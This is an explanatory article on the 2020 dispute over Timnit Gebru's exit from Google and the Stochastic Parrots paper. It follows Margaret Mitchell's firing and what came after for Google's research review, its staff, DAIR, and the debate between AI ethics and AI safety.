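Gebru had told Dean about the draft of the Stochastic Parrots paper in October 2020, and he replied that it was not his area but that he "would definitely learn from reading it". She had also told the communications department. Vice reports that she submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and that it was approved a day later. She and her co-authors also sent it to about 30 other researchers for comment, including people who build large language models and people they expected to disagree.

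On Thursday 19 November, a 4:30 p.m. meeting appeared in Gebru's calendar about two and a half hours before it was due to start. At the meeting Megan Kacholia, a vice-president of engineering at Google Research and Bengio's superior, told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. By Gebru's account, Kacholia said that product leaders and others had found the work unacceptable but was vague about their reasons. Gebru started crying.

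Kacholia then gave Bengio a document listing the paper's faults, with instructions to read it to Gebru but not send it. He read it aloud on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's memory and notes, the document contained no specific edits. It said the paper treated some topics "casually" and was too bleak about the technology, and that Google had engineered all its own uses of large language models to avoid the problems described.

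Gebru spent the rest of the holiday on a six-page response, which she called "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google" because she did not know who had written the criticisms. (The published paper lists Mitchell's affiliation as "The Aether", which looks like a reference to this title.) Gebru sent the response to Kacholia on 27 November and said she hoped for a conversation "rather than just further orders". On Monday 30 November, Kacholia replied, asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names. Gebru, by then on a road trip across the country, tweeted about "censorship and intimidation" of people who work on AI ethics.

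On Tuesday 1 December, Gebru sent two emails. In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent review process for later papers. Otherwise, she would leave the company after taking time to make sure her team wouldn't be too unsettled.

The second email went to Brain Women and Allies. Platformer published the full text in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru told her colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference". She wrote that women made up about 14% of the organisation's hires that year, and 39% of Bengio's hires although he had no incentive to hire them. Then she described what had happened to her paper and asked whether anyone else had ever received feedback through "a privileged and confidential document to HR".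 She suggested outside pressure on the company, and credited the Congressional Black Caucus with forcing technology companies to report their diversity figures.

The next evening, one of Gebru's staff messaged her to ask whether she had resigned. She then found an email from Kacholia in her personal inbox. Google had already cut off her company account. "We cannot agree as you are requesting," Kacholia wrote. She said that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects" and that parts of Gebru's email to the women's list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

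### Two accounts of the review

Dean gave the company's account in an email to staff on 3 December, which Platformer also printed. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for this kind of review, and that it "was approved for submission and submitted" before the reviewers had responded. He said a group from several departments then examined it "as part of our regular process" and found that it ignored too much relevant research, such as recent work on making large models more efficient and reducing their biases.

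On 7 December, Google Walkout for Real Change, the group behind the 2018 walkout, published a letter in which members of Gebru's team answered the point about notice. Vice reported that they had collected data on internal reviews and found that most approvals came right before a deadline and 41% came after it. If those figures are right, Google had a two-week rule but seldom enforced it. The figures come from one side of the dispute, but Google had the same records and did not respond to Vice's request for comment. Dean himself also wrote in his email that someone had approved the paper, so the authors had not simply bypassed the system.

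The complaint about missing research is harder to reconcile with a normal review process. Information Age quotes Nicolas Le Roux, a Google scientist, as saying that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". Dean had a point about some gaps, such as the research on efficiency, but authors normally fix such gaps by revising, and the final version was not due until January. Gebru says she repeatedly asked whether Google wanted her to add or remove a section and got no answer.

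Google later told Simonite that managers had not been more open with Gebru partly because they feared she would spread the feedback around the company. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper or why. One employee said that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. Others suspected that rival Responsible AI teams thought Gebru was doing work that belonged to them.

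### A resignation or a firing

Both sides agree on most of what Gebru wrote to Kacholia. Google argues that she set conditions for staying, that it refused them, and that by her own terms she would therefore leave. Dean wrote that the company would "accept and respect her decision to resign". His email leaves out her offer to take her name off the paper.

Gebru argues that offering to leave later, after a handover, is not resigning with immediate effect. She had expected to negotiate a date. She tweeted that evening that Dean had fired her "for my email to Brain women and Allies", according to Columbia Journalism Review. She later said she couldn't imagine Dean starting the process and was surprised he had agreed to it. Her manager, Bengio, was unaware of any resignation, according to Vice.

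Vice also says that under California law, a company that immediately terminates someone who has given notice for a later date has fired them. That may not settle the matter, because Gebru had offered to work out a date but had not named one. Google might also have had practical reasons not to keep a manager who was planning to leave and had just told hundreds of colleagues to stop working on diversity programmes. But the exit was closer to a dismissal than to an ordinary resignation in that Google chose the date and Kacholia gave Gebru's conduct as a reason for bringing it forward.

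### Other papers under review

Later in December, Reuters reported that Google had added another stage of review that year. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a copy of the Reuters story, explains that the standard review looked for problems such as disclosure of trade secrets. The new policy, which three employees said began in June 2020, also required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying a sensitive topic. It covered dozens of topics, including China, the oil industry, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.

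Reuters found that Google had asked researchers not to cast its technology in a negative light in at least three papers. For one, about software that recommends content, a senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though without hiding the real challenges. A draft had raised concerns that such systems could promote disinformation and unfair results. The published version says they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content" and drops all references to Google products. In another paper, researchers softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate.

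The third was "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models", the experiment that Bender and colleagues cited on privacy. On 8 February 2021 Nicholas Carlini, one of its authors, emailed hundreds of colleagues about what he called "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. According to BusinessLive's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), he said the lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had made the authors delete references to Google technology and the finding that the models leaked copyrighted text. Google denied trying to control the paper's tone and said it had corrected inaccurate legal terms. That might explain why the lawyers objected to the word "breach", but it is a poor explanation for replacing "concerns".

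These cases support Dean on one point, since Google also intervened late in other people's papers, but it treated Gebru's differently. The extraction paper was published under Google's name after changes and over 100 emails with reviewers, while Gebru's team got an order to withdraw and a document they could not read. Reuters could not determine whether the Stochastic Parrots paper had gone through the sensitive topics review, which Dean told staff in February "is and was confusing".

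### The response

*Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* (Kahn, 2020) reported that an open letter supporting Gebru had more than 1,400 signatures by the morning of 4 December, nearly 600 of them from Google employees. Nearly 2,700 Google employees and about 4,300 people from universities, industry and civil society eventually signed it. They called her exit "unprecedented research censorship" and "an act of retaliation". Deborah Raji, the lead author of the paper on internal audits, tweeted that Gebru would "risk everything to protect those she has hired" (quoted in Fortune, 2020).

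Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, sent all staff a memo on 9 December. He apologised that Gebru's exit had led some people to "question their place at Google" and promised to examine the events before it. CBS News' *Google CEO Says Company Will Review Abrupt Exit Of AI Scholar* notes that he called it neither a firing nor a resignation. In Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020), Gebru summarised the memo as "I'm sorry for how it played out", with no apology for what Google had done to her.

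On 16 December Alex Hanna sent Pichai a list of demands on behalf of the Ethical AI team. Eidelson and Bergen (2020), in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*, report that the team wanted Google to:

- offer Gebru a job at a higher level than her old one
- remove Kacholia from the team's reporting chain
- have Dean and Kacholia apologise to Gebru
- commit publicly to academic integrity
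- train managers in racial literacy.

The team also asked for an explanation of the exit, openness about how Google reviewed papers, and an investigation of how it handled complaints about working conditions. On the same day, nine Democrats in Congress, led by Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Pichai. According to the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2020), they asked about his plans to review the exit and about Google's policies on publishing research.

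Gebru and her supporters also faced online harassment. The Daily Dot describes a man who repeatedly tagged her, Bender and others in tweets, many linking to his paper attacking her research as political. Gebru said he was stalking her and her colleagues. One woman said that after she blocked him, he began emailing her screenshots of her own tweets to show he was still watching.

### Mitchell's suspension and firing

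Mitchell stayed at Google and criticised it openly. She told Reuters that if the company stopped research on grounds unrelated to its quality, it would have "a serious problem of censorship". In an email to the company, quoted by VentureBeat, she called firing Gebru "a really, really, really terrible decision". In January, when Pichai was due to meet leaders of historically Black colleges about hiring, Mitchell tweeted that a company with a history of alienating Black women could either try to undo the damage or look for "more Black people to like you".

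Mitchell was also collecting evidence. Sources inside Google told Simonite that she had written a script to retrieve notes from her company Gmail account about incidents she considered discriminatory. A source cited in Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) said the script searched her messages for examples of discriminatory treatment of Gebru.

On 19 January 2021 Google locked Margaret Mitchell out of its network and began an investigation. Google said that the lockout was automatic. It also said that its systems had detected an account that "exfiltrated thousands of files and shared them with multiple external accounts" (Kahn 2021, *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*). In computer security, to "exfiltrate" data is to copy it out of a protected system.

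Mitchell remained suspended for a month. On 19 February she tweeted "I'm fired." Google cited several violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including the exfiltration of "confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees" (Axios, *Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). The company also said it had followed the recommendations of investigators and a review committee (Business Standard, *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*). Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, and a company lawyer told her team about the firing at a meeting called at short notice, and gave little explanation.

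Mitchell replied on Twitter that she had acted "to raise concerns about race and gender inequity" and to speak up about Gebru's firing. Her reply explained her motives but did not deny that she moved files. Google has not said which documents she took. Messages about discrimination would probably name colleagues, so the "private data of other employees" could have been part of the evidence she was collecting, but that would not explain the business documents. Hanna accused the company of running a "smear campaign" against both women. Google had also cited data security when it fired Berland and Spiers, and the labour board alleged that its real aim was to discourage activism. The similarity is some reason for suspicion, but it is not evidence about what Mitchell did.

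### Google's investigation

Hours before Mitchell's tweet, Dean told staff that the investigation into Gebru's exit was over. Google did not publish the findings. He wrote that the company "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity" and apologised for that, but did not say whether anyone had broken a rule or whether the order to withdraw the paper had been right.

He announced that human resources staff would review "sensitive" departures and that Google would more than double the number of people working on employee retention, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. The pay of executives at vice-president level and above would also depend partly on progress on diversity. This addressed one complaint in Gebru's email to the women's list, that leaders had no incentive to hire more women.

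Google also promised to simplify its review of papers. At a staff meeting that day, according to a recording heard by Reuters, managers said teams were trying out a questionnaire to assess a project's risks, and most papers would not need extra checks. Ghahramani, whom Dean had asked to clarify the sensitive topics rules, said of research critical of Google that the company needed to be "comfortable with that discomfort." Dean said he wanted ethical AI research, but objected to citing an environmental figure "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better ones. Google had not yet published its recalculation of that figure. A source at the company later told Simonite that, under the new guidance, research on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams than before.

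## What followed for staff, research and Google, 2021 to 2026

On 4 January 2021, a month after Gebru's exit, more than 200 workers at Google and its sister companies announced that they had formed the Alphabet Workers Union, which had over 600 members by the end of the week. According to Michigan Public's *Google Workers Speak Out About Why They Formed A Union* (2021), organisers had planned to launch later in the year but brought the date forward because of what happened to Gebru. In San Jose Inside's *We Are Responsible for the Technology We Bring into the World*, two of the union's leaders listed her case as the latest of many grievances. Alex Hanna announced on the first day that she had joined, and Mitchell was also a member.

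The Alphabet Workers Union's organisers first met the Communications Workers of America, the larger union they later joined, in January 2020. The union's *Our History* traces it to earlier protests, such as those over a censored search engine for China and the handling of sexual harassment, and does not mention Gebru. Her exit explains the timing of the launch and probably brought in some early members, but the union would very likely have existed without it.

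The union is also weaker than its publicity might suggest. Its 600 members were under half a percent of Alphabet's roughly 130,000 employees. Reuters' *Google workers form small union, eyeing more protests over working conditions* explains that under American law the company can ignore a union's demands until a majority of employees support it. The union has been more useful to individuals. Fortune (2021) reports that in the union's first months it complained about the suspension of a worker named Wait, who was back at work with back pay about two weeks later. In 2023 the union accused Alphabet of ending the contracts of most Google Help workers while they were trying to unionise.

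### New managers and departures

On 18 February 2021, the day before it fired Mitchell, Google put the Ethical AI team and several other Responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak. Croak, an engineering vice-president, had been working on keeping Google's services running and had chaired a tense meeting between managers and Black employees a few days after Gebru's exit. Fortune reports that Kacholia would no longer oversee these researchers, which met one of the team's demands from December. Croak reported to Dean, so he remained in charge.

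In a video announcing her appointment, Croak said there was "quite a lot of conflict" in the field and that she wanted people to discuss it more diplomatically. She reasonably asked whose definition of fairness Google should use. But the team's main complaints were about how Google reviewed papers and treated the people who wrote them, and more diplomatic discussion would not have resolved those. VentureBeat's *Google's new AI ethics lead calls for more diplomatic conversation* points out that neither the video nor the accompanying blog post mentioned Gebru or Mitchell.

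AI News (2021) reported on 5 February that several AI experts had quit after Gebru's exit. A director who had worked at Google for 16 years, most recently on user safety, also resigned that winter and said that Google's treatment of Gebru had ended his wish to stay.

Samy Bengio, whom Gebru and Mitchell had considered an ally, resigned on 6 April 2021, after the reorganisation had taken the Ethical AI team away from him. Losing part of his job is a plausible reason for leaving, but he did not give it. His farewell email did not mention Gebru, Mitchell or the dispute, according to *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021). He soon joined Apple.

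Hanna and Dylan Baker, an engineer on the team, left in February 2022 to work with Gebru again. Hanna's public resignation letter described technology companies as white organisations whose ordinary practices hold back workers who are not white. A year earlier, a team member named Baker had told 48 Hills (2021) that working in ethical AI felt like being a climate scientist at ExxonMobil, which did advanced research on global warming and later paid to have it refuted.

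In 2021, Mitchell joined Hugging Face, the company whose site did most to spread her model cards. She continued to publish on how developers should document what they build and on what they should avoid building. In a 2025 paper, she and three Hugging Face colleagues argued against developing fully autonomous AI agents, on the grounds that risks to people grow as they hand over more control.

### DAIR

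Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR, on 2 December 2021, exactly a year after her employment at Google ended. The Washington Post reported that it started with $3.7 million from foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Open Society. She wanted its researchers to be able to live in the communities they studied and to choose their research questions without a company's permission.

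One of DAIR's first projects used satellite images to study how segregation in South African cities has outlasted apartheid. Official statistics put townships and wealthy suburbs in the same category, so the researchers labelled the townships separately and trained a model to find them. In 2024 DAIR worked with two German institutions on an inquiry in which data labellers and content moderators investigated their own working conditions. Hanna, Gebru's colleague at DAIR, and Emily Bender published *The AI Con*, a book for general readers, in 2025. Gebru's memoir, *Deep Unlearning*, followed in 2026.

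In September 2026 Gebru was one of four winners of the Right Livelihood Award, a Swedish prize for work towards a more just and peaceful world. ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026) says the foundation chose from 200 nominations. The foundation praised her for "challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence", which fits her work since leaving Google better than her earlier work on model cards and datasheets.

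Dean stayed at Google and became its chief scientist in 2023, when the company merged Google Brain with DeepMind. *Google DeepMind shakeup* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left in August 2026, after almost 27 years, to found a company called Discovery Loop with three other senior researchers. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group, suggested to The Verge that a deal between Google and the US Department of Defense may have contributed to Dean's departure. That is an outsider's guess, and there is no evidence linking the departure to the 2020 dispute.

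### Sponsorship and grants

Google also lost some goodwill among academics over the exits. In early March 2021 FAccT, the conference about to publish the Stochastic Parrots paper, suspended Google's sponsorship for the year. Michael Ekstrand, who helped run the conference's sponsorship, told VentureBeat that keeping Google "would not be in the best interests of the community" (*AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*). Gebru had co-founded the conference, but Ekstrand said she took no part in the decision. DeepMind, which Alphabet also owned, had sponsored the conference too. The suspension did not rule out money from other large technology companies.

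Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at Western University in Ontario, applied for a Google research award in late November 2020 because he thought the company was building an excellent ethics team. When Google offered him $60,000 on 10 March, he turned it down in solidarity with Gebru, Mitchell and their colleagues. KTVZ's *Google wants to give researchers money* reports that his department had enough funding for him to manage without the award, and that he acknowledged many people could not afford to refuse. Vijay Chidambaram, who had received $30,000 from Google in 2018, said he would take no more. Two robotics researchers stayed away from a Google event.

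In May 2021, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP, three groups that support under-represented researchers, condemned the dismissals and said they would no longer accept Google's sponsorship. This was probably a harder decision than Stark's, because such groups depend on sponsors to pay for travel and workshops.

All of this was small compared with Google's spending. The company said it had made over 6,500 academic grants in 15 years and that Stark was the first person to refuse one. The International Conference on Machine Learning, a much larger event than FAccT, remained open to Google's sponsorship. The boycott could hurt Google's reputation among potential hires but could not make the field financially independent.

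### Should companies fund research on AI's harms?

Stark's decision was part of an older argument about technology companies' funding of AI ethics. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compared this funding with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. According to VentureBeat's summary, the paper found that nearly 60% of researchers at four prominent universities had taken money from large technology companies.

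Taking the money does not prove that anyone changed a result. The better argument about capture is that a field can neglect questions its funders dislike even if every paper is honest. A company gives grants to people whose questions it finds useful or at least harmless. Those people can hire more students, publish more and sit on more committees, and the students learn which subjects attract funding. Company employees also help to organise the main conferences. Meredith Whittaker added in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that academics who want to study the largest models need computing power and data that only a few companies have. Even researchers who refuse grants may therefore need a company's permission to do their work.

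The main argument for doing this research inside companies is access, which is also what makes internal audits useful. The Ethical AI team could sometimes get a product changed, as it did with Smart Reply. Company researchers have also produced some of the best evidence against their own employers. Gebru was at Microsoft when *Gender Shades* exposed flaws in Microsoft's face classifier, and Google employees helped write both the Stochastic Parrots paper and the study that extracted private data from language models. Foundation money isn't neutral either, because foundations have their own causes.

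Both arguments are sound, because they apply to different questions. Companies are often good at finding faults that they want to fix and can fix cheaply. They are much less reliable at judging whether they should be building a profitable product at all, a question the Stochastic Parrots paper came close to raising. If a company publishes nothing on such a question, its researchers may still have doubts.

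Gebru told Satyanarayana in June 2026 that research should not depend on companies or the military for money. She gave Te Hiku Media as an example of an alternative. It is a small organisation in New Zealand that builds tools for reviving languages and runs them on its own computing cluster. This approach works well for building useful things on a small budget, but it doesn't help much with examining the leading companies' models. To do that, independent researchers would need a legal right of access or the companies' cooperation.

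### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Researchers also disagree about which harms deserve attention. Those in AI ethics, including Gebru and her co-authors, mostly study harms that are already happening, such as discrimination and the mistreatment of workers. Those in AI safety worry more about future systems that people may be unable to control. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a leading computer scientist and Samy Bengio's brother, both signed it. The letter's first citation was to the Stochastic Parrots paper.

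The paper's four listed authors rejected this use of their work within days, in a statement on DAIR's website. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic text and images, but objected that it made the systems sound more powerful than they were and treated the danger as a future one. They pointed to companies that were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

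Gebru has since put more emphasis on motives. She told Duran in November 2026 that she had asked Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI more than climate change. He replied that climate change would not kill everyone, but AI could. In her view, wealthy men who talk like this are saying that they must control the technology themselves because it would be disastrous in anyone else's hands. She also linked the warnings to OpenAI's and Anthropic's stock market plans and their hopes for defence contracts.

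She is right that a company can profit from describing its product as dangerously powerful, but such a warning can still be true, and many of the people who give it have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. He told Rolling Stone that year that bias and discrimination needed urgent attention, but that he thought machines more intelligent than people were a more serious threat. The first objection, that the letter exaggerated what the systems could do, has also lost much of its force since AI's recent results in mathematics.

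Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three survey experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read headlines about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and they remained more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The experiments measured public concern, so the two causes may still compete for research money and legislators' time.

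The two groups want many of the same things from companies, including disclosure, outside testing and legal liability, but much of their disagreement is about trust. A pause or a licence gives someone power over the technology, and Gebru doubts that it would go to anyone but the companies and billionaires who already have it.

### From LaMDA to Bard

At its developer conference in May 2021, three months after Mitchell's firing, Google presented LaMDA, a large conversational language model. Around the same time, Dean told the news site CNET that the company had taken a "reputational hit" and needed to move past it. The Verge's *Google made AI language the centerpiece of I/O* directly connects the launch with the exits. It quotes Whittaker, who argued that Google must have had the plan for LaMDA in place when it tried to stop the paper. She may be right about the timing, but that alone doesn't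 show that Google tried to stop the paper because of LaMDA. Also in May, Croak said that Google would double its Responsible AI staff to 200.

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, told The Washington Post that he believed LaMDA was sentient. Google said the evidence did not support his claim, suspended him and later fired him for breaking its confidentiality rules. Gebru and Mitchell responded in the same newspaper with an article headed "We warned Google that people might believe AI was sentient. Now it's happening." They wrote that their paper had described this danger, and put most of the blame on companies and researchers who encouraged the belief by describing their systems as steps towards human-like intelligence. Lemoine's case supports their warning, because he was convinced even though he worked on such systems professionally.

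Google did not release LaMDA widely, and OpenAI's ChatGPT overtook it in public attention in November 2022. Google announced a chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. The company's market value fell by $100 billion in one day after a promotional video contained a mistake. Tech Brew's *How Google's 2021 AI ethics debate foreshadowed the future* (2023) linked criticism of the hurried launch to the earlier dispute.

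That April, Davey Alba and Julia Love of Bloomberg reported that testers had criticised Bard before it opened to the public on 21 March. One had called it "a pathological liar", and another had said its advice on scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. Alba and Love also reported that Jen Gennai, who led the team that checked products against Google's AI principles, had overruled her reviewers' judgement that Bard was not ready. They had spoken to 18 current and former employees and seen internal documents.

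Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited experimental launch with safeguards. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority. In these replies, neither Gennai nor Google denied that the reviewers had advised against launching. Managers may reasonably overrule reviewers, and Google did label Bard an experiment. But the audit paper that Raji wrote with the Ethical AI team had identified this weakness in internal reviews. The people who run them report to the people who want to launch. Alba and Love described the exits of Gebru and Mitchell as part of the background, but did not claim that they caused the decision on Bard.

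### Later reorganisations and limits on publishing

Google kept rearranging the teams that did this work. In January 2024 Wired reported that the company had broken up Gennai's team after she left it and moved most of the staff to the department that handles abuse of Google's products. In April Pichai moved Google Research's Responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models. The move could make their advice more timely, but it also put them in an organisation under great pressure to release models quickly and partly undid the arrangement Croak had been appointed to run. Pichai presented it as a way to speed up the work and did not connect it with the earlier dispute.

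Publishing became harder for researchers across Google. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Dean had told researchers to hold back papers until Google had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI and more layers of approval. Current and former researchers said the company was especially reluctant to publish results that would help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival ones. One said the company had blocked a paper on a weakness in ChatGPT because the paper might look like an attack on OpenAI. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws.

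Competition was the main reason for these limits, and they had little to do with Gebru's paper. A company may fairly keep a valuable invention secret for a while, but withholding unflattering comparisons is closer to what happened in 2020, when lawyers and managers softened papers that criticised Google's technology. If the researchers' account is right, outsiders should be cautious about treating DeepMind's publications as a complete record of what it knows about its own models.

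### Claims of discrimination

Google also faced pressure over its treatment of Black employees. In 2021 a group of Democratic senators led by Cory Booker asked Alphabet to commission an independent audit of its effects on racial equality. The Nathan Cummings Foundation, a shareholder, made a similar proposal that November. Both cited Gebru's case. The proposal failed at the June 2022 annual meeting, where Alphabet's founders controlled a majority of the votes. Google still published a civil rights audit by a law firm in March 2023.

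Reuters reported in December 2021 that California's civil rights agency was investigating Google's treatment of its Black women employees. Three months later April Curley, who had recruited for Google at historically Black colleges, sued the company. She said it placed Black employees in lower-level jobs, paid them less and denied them promotion. Gebru's supporters often mentioned the two women together, but Google had dismissed Curley in September 2020, before the dispute over Gebru's paper began.

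In February 2025 Google dropped its targets for hiring people from under-represented groups, citing recent court decisions and its obligations as a federal contractor. That May it agreed to pay $50 million to settle Curley's lawsuit on behalf of at least 4,000 Black employees in California and New York. Google denied breaking the law, and no court decided whether it had.
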